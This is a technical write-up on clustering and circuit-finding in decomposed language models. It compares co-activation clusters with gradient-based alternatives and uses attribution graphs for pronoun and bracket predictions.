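The language model decomposed with VPD has no true grouping to recover, so Mayner tested whether clusters were useful for controlling the model's behavior. The original plan required the test text and the clustering text to come from different documents, but this was impossible to check because the shuffled dataset had no document labels. Mayner recorded an amended plan that separated 977 text sequences by exact content, with 195 for choosing the number of clusters and 196 for the final test. Different sequences from the same document could still appear in both the clustering and test text.

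The compression test measures how well a limited set of clusters reproduces the whole model's next-token predictions. It masks the remaining clusters, computes the KL divergence from the original predictions, and averages it over a range of total ranks. On the validation text, 1,024 clusters gave the lowest average divergence, 0.0080, compared with 0.0094 for 512 and 0.0107 for 2,048.

On the test text, tangent-field clusters did 0.0129 more damage than continuous co-activation clusters, and K-FAC clusters did 0.0109 more, with both intervals far from zero. These differences are large relative to the validation average, which covers all three affinities. If the damage was similar on the two sets of text, nearly all of it came from the gradient-based clusters. The direction-free control did only 0.0070 more damage than co-activation, so it beat K-FAC, tangent-field and Fisher, even though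 directional information was expected to help.

Co-activation had an advantage in this test because VPD trains the importance scores for nearly the same task, masking pieces that aren't needed. Clusters built from these scores tend to contain pieces that can be masked together, whereas a cluster built another way may require keeping several unneeded pieces to keep one needed piece. The test therefore shows that co-activation clusters are efficient units for masking, but it is weaker evidence that they are mechanisms.

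Mayner then tested two behaviors, closing brackets and other delimiters (60 prompts per run) and choosing a possessive pronoun (16 prompts per run). *Necessity* is the fall in the correct token's log-probability when the clusters selected for the behavior are removed. *Recovery* is the share of the model's performance that returns when only those clusters are active. Co-activation scored highest on both necessity and recovery for both behaviors. Removing its clusters lowered the log-probability by about 7 to 8 nats more than removing the competing measures' clusters did, and 7 nats is a factor of about 1,100 in probability. On possessive pronouns, its recovery was 0.96 higher than tangent-field's and 0.85 higher than K-FAC's.

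One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the target. The clusters found by co-activation recovered 99.9 percent of the performance by themselves, while those from the two rival measures recovered almost none. Removing the co-activation clusters reduced performance by 14.2 nats, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 nats for the rival clusters.

A loss of 14.2 nats makes "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, more than removing a pronoun rule should. The model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so even a uniform guess would give "her" a higher probability than it had after the ablation. The clusters probably contained parts the model needs for much of its output.

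The off-target measure, which records how much an ablation disrupts unrelated text, also favored both rivals. On delimiters, for example, tangent-field clusters caused 6.2 less KL divergence than co-activation clusters. Under the preregistered rule, the rivals' losses in necessity and recovery outweighed this advantage, and Mayner recommends keeping continuous co-activation for this model without claiming that it is always best. But a cluster full of generally useful subcomponents would also score high on necessity and recovery and poorly on the off-target measure. The behavior tests cannot distinguish such a cluster from one that isolates the pronoun or delimiter mechanism.

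An interaction test that might have shown whether the members of a cluster depend on one another produced no result. It required 256 exactly matched pairs for each comparison, and the co-activation clusters yielded none in any of the four runs.

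## From clusters to circuits: what co-activation misses

High necessity and recovery scores show that a behavior depends on a cluster, but not how the cluster's members work together. A parameter component is a set of weights that the network uses as a unit, whereas a circuit is a set of parts that interact to produce one behavior, even if the network also uses some of them for other behaviors. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition of a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that is sufficient for the behavior. Its nodes are parts such as attention heads, and its directed edges are causal dependencies between them.

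An introductory post, *making sense of parameter space decomposition*, uses a bicycle to compare two ways of finding a mechanism. One way to find the braking mechanism is to remove parts one at a time and list the ones the bicycle can't brake without. This only works if the researcher already has a behavior in mind. The other way is to test every part in every situation and group the parts that matter in exactly the same situations. The two methods can give different results. Tires, for example, would be on the braking list, but they wouldn't be grouped with the brake pads because they also matter when nobody is braking.

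Clustering by co-activation groups subcomponents by the inputs on which they are active. To find circuits in VPD's language model, Bushnaq and colleagues instead start from a behavior, which doesn't require clusters.

### Pruning for one prediction

Most prompts involve hundreds of subcomponents, because the importance scores cover everything the model needs for its predictions at every position. To isolate a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and optimize the importance scores again on one prompt. The new loss is

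−½ log p_random(y) − ½ log p_adversarial(y) + λ Σ |g|^p,

where y is the predicted token and the two probabilities come from running the model with random and adversarial masks. The last term penalizes importance, as in the original training, and a larger λ gives a smaller graph. Only subcomponents with a nonzero original score can become nodes. The adversary can attack only these too, since otherwise it could change the output by combining small amounts of noise from thousands of inactive pieces.

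Gradients supply the edges between the remaining subcomponents. Let h_c = V_cᵀx be the strength of the incoming signal along the direction that subcomponent c reads. The attribution from a to b is

attr(a → b) = (∂h_b/∂h_a)* × h_a × g_a.

If h_a is 4, a is fully important, and h_b rises by 0.5 for each unit of h_a, then the attribution is 2. The star means the gradient can't pass through any other subcomponent, so the edge measures only a's direct effect on b. Most edges connect subcomponents at the same token position, but within an attention layer an edge can run from a key or value subcomponent at an earlier token to an output subcomponent at a later one.

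### "The princess lost her crown"

On this prompt, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Pruning leaves 150 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest edges back from the output.

One edge comes from a piece of the last layer's attention output matrix at "lost". Its strongest inputs are a value piece and a key piece at "princess". The value piece gets its information from two feed-forward pieces in the first layer, which connect to the word "princess". This path appears to carry the attribute "female" from "princess" to "lost". The key piece and its matching query are important on almost every token, so the model seems to be moving information forward from the preceding token, as it does in most text, rather than selecting a gendered noun.

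The other edge comes from feed-forward pieces in the third layer at "lost". One piece responds mainly to verbs, and the next is often important when an object pronoun is likely. This path seems to detect the verb and so make an object pronoun more probable.

As a check, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output piece from the full model, and the top prediction changed to "his". When they repeated the pruning without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, almost exactly the ones on the two paths. The table shows the probability of "her" with each graph.

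| Masks | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores used directly | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Without an adversary, six pieces seem to predict "her" better than the whole network does, because the pruning also removed parts that make other words more likely. When adversarial masks partly restore those parts, the prediction of "her" almost disappears. A 14-piece graph pruned with random masks alone failed in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on finding circuits has this problem, because it searched for removable parts without an adversary.

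The 150-piece graph is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The adversary had only four optimization steps, so a longer search might lower it further.

For "The prince lost his crown", pruning leaves 160 pieces, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the princess graph. The verb path is in both graphs, but the pieces that carry "female" are missing from the prince graph. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six pieces from the smallest prince graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless the text contradicts them.

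### What an edge leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that an attribution graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. Each edge is a single number that measures how strongly one piece influenced another on a single prompt. It doesn't give the function that connects them. In the earlier example, an attribution of 2 at h_a = 4 doesn't determine what h_b would be at h_a = 8, because there may be a nonlinear step in between.

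Gradients can also underestimate an influence. If an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to that token's key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the key entirely could still redirect the head's attention.

A full account would describe the nonlinear steps, and clusters might help with this. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly pairs of feed-forward pieces interact at the model's neurons. In the first layer, many of the large interactions were between members of the same cluster, and many others involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. If this holds more widely, researchers could study each cluster's internal interactions separately. But the estimate multiplies how much two pieces connect to the same neurons by how much they are active at the same positions. Members of clusters built from co-activation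 will tend to score high on the second quantity whether or not they interact.

### Queries and keys at different positions

Clustering can join pieces from different layers if they matter at the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues' other case study is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close an angle bracket after "v". Three of the 158 pieces in the graph for this prompt belong to one cluster. They come from the value matrices of the second and third layers and matter mainly on opening angle brackets. The attention output pieces that deliver the information matter later, at "v", so comparing scores at the same position gives little reason to add them to the cluster.

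Attention makes this a general problem. A head compares a query at one token with keys at that token and earlier ones, and gets its information from the position with the best match. The query and the key often matter at different positions.

A standard example is the induction head, which helps a model predict "B" after "A" if "B" followed "A" earlier in the text. An earlier attention layer adds to B's representation the information that B came after A. When A reappears, its query matches that information, and the induction head copies B's identity to the current position.

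Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a network with two attention layers on this task alone. Each sequence contains a special token s twice, at a random place and at the end. The network must predict m, the token that follows the first s. They decomposed the network with a version of SPD whose importance scores can depend on other tokens in the sequence. The decomposition used 16 subcomponents, 11 in the second layer's value matrix and one in each of the other five matrices. The table gives the average number that were important at each position.

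| Matrix | First s | m | Final s | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, the query at m matches the key at the first s, which marks m as coming after s. In the second layer, the query at the final s matches the key at m, and about five value pieces carry m's identity forward. Christensen and Smith think this takes several pieces because the network has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

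They pieced the circuit together by hand, using the positions where each subcomponent matters and the role of its matrix. The MDL method would instead separate the query from the key in both pairs, because the two almost never matter at the same token. It would also tend to merge the first layer's query with the second layer's key, since both are important at m and almost nowhere else. These two pieces belong to the same circuit, but the merged group would contain only half of each query–key match.

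The same difficulty arises in VPD's language model. One query piece in its second layer is important on some forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It works with a key piece for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", which helps the model recognize phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering cannot detect circuits that span positions. The query and key that attend to preceding tokens avoid this problem only because both are important at almost every position.

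One possible fix is to count how often two pieces are important anywhere in the same sequence. In the toy network, this would join both query–key pairs, because all four pieces matter in every sequence. But Bushnaq and colleagues used 512-token sequences, and in sequences that long, fairly common pieces would often occur together even if they were unrelated.

Another approach is to link pieces through the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues already measure how strongly query and key pieces interact when they analyze attention, but their clustering cost doesn't use this information. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, base their circuits on such links. When piece a feeds into piece b, they score the connection as

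mean[g_b × e_a] × (U_a · V_b).

Here e_a is the strength of a's contribution at a token, and g_b is 1 if b is active there and 0 otherwise. The last factor measures how well the direction a writes matches the direction b reads. If b can't read what a writes, the score is zero even if a and b are always active together. Queries and keys don't feed into each other, so Cao and colleagues use a separate score for them in each attention head.

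Weight-based links can join a query to a key across positions. In an induction head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, they connect a query piece that is active on names to a key piece that is active on tokens following names. Removing the pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern, which is direct evidence that the two work together. The match is coarser than the head's task, because the key piece responds to a token after any name, not specifically to one after "John". The pieces also come from a different decomposition method, which omits VPD's loss terms for matching the original weights and withstanding ablation, so the example doesn't show how well such links would work on VPD's pieces. The result is also a set of connections, so a researcher who wants components still has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

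### Pieces that belong to several mechanisms

The query piece for "is" works with two different keys. A clustering that puts every subcomponent in exactly one group must either merge all three pieces, which loses the distinction between the two detectors, or separate the query from at least one key. The key piece that helps carry "female" from "princess" to "lost" has far more partners. It also appears in the bracket graph, where it helps move information from "u" to "v". No single group can contain this piece and also keep pronouns separate from brackets.

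One reply is that such a piece is a mechanism in its own right. Moving information forward from the preceding token is a general operation that many circuits can use. On this view, the partition is acceptable as long as nobody expects one cluster to contain everything behind a behavior. This argument works well for the previous-token key but less well for the "is" query, which has a narrower role and only two strong partners among the keys.

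Circuits avoid the restriction because they can overlap. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain wider behavior by taking the union of the parts that explain single prompts. The princess and prince graphs together would contain 150 + 160 − 95 = 215 pieces. In principle, this combined set should produce the right pronoun on both prompts, because the extra pieces from one graph should be harmless on the other. That depends on whether the scores correctly indicate which pieces can be removed, and neither graph fully withstands adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness the approach needs.

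### Clustering during training

Grouping the pieces only after training also makes the ablation test stricter than necessary, because each piece then has its own mask during training. For example, two pieces that add 3 and −3 to the same signal cancel. If both are scored as unimportant, an adversary can switch off only one and change the signal by 3, whereas a shared mask would keep their sum at zero. A shared mask limits the possible ablations to the diagonal of the square that two separate masks cover. For a block of 50 pieces, separate masks let the adversary vary 50 numbers instead of one.

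VPD may therefore have to mark pieces as important only because an adversary could split them, which would make its descriptions longer. Some of the damage found in long adversarial searches could also come from splitting pieces that belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this matters much in practice. One way to find out is to repeat the searches with a shared mask for each cluster and measure how much of the damage disappears.

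One proposed remedy is to cluster during training, so that the current groups determine which subcomponents share a mask. This could shorten the descriptions, but it would make the scores and the groups depend on each other. If an early mistake put two unrelated subcomponents in one group, they would share a mask from then on, and training would no longer test whether the network can do without just one of them. The procedure would therefore need a way to split groups.

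### Whether the pieces need grouping

These limits matter less if researchers can understand the pieces one at a time, as Bushnaq and colleagues mostly did. But their evidence comes from a four-layer model, and Cao and colleagues got much worse results when they applied VPD to one weight matrix from each of three larger models. They gave an AI judge four text examples on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20 percent of the time. For VPD's pieces, the judge was right 37 percent of the time on GPT-2 small, 20 percent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent on Qwen-3-8B. For pieces from Cao and colleagues' own method, it was right 57 to 68 percent of the time.

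The low scores may mean that VPD failed to find real structure in these matrices. But the pieces of a large block would also make no sense individually, and VPD's pieces on Gemma were often active on the same tokens. Because the test scored each piece separately, it can't show whether grouping would have made them easier to understand.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's ordinary feed-forward neurons are already sparse, predictable units that can be described concisely, so researchers may not need learned parts at all. Their argument doesn't cover attention, which contains the query–key pairs that co-activation misses.
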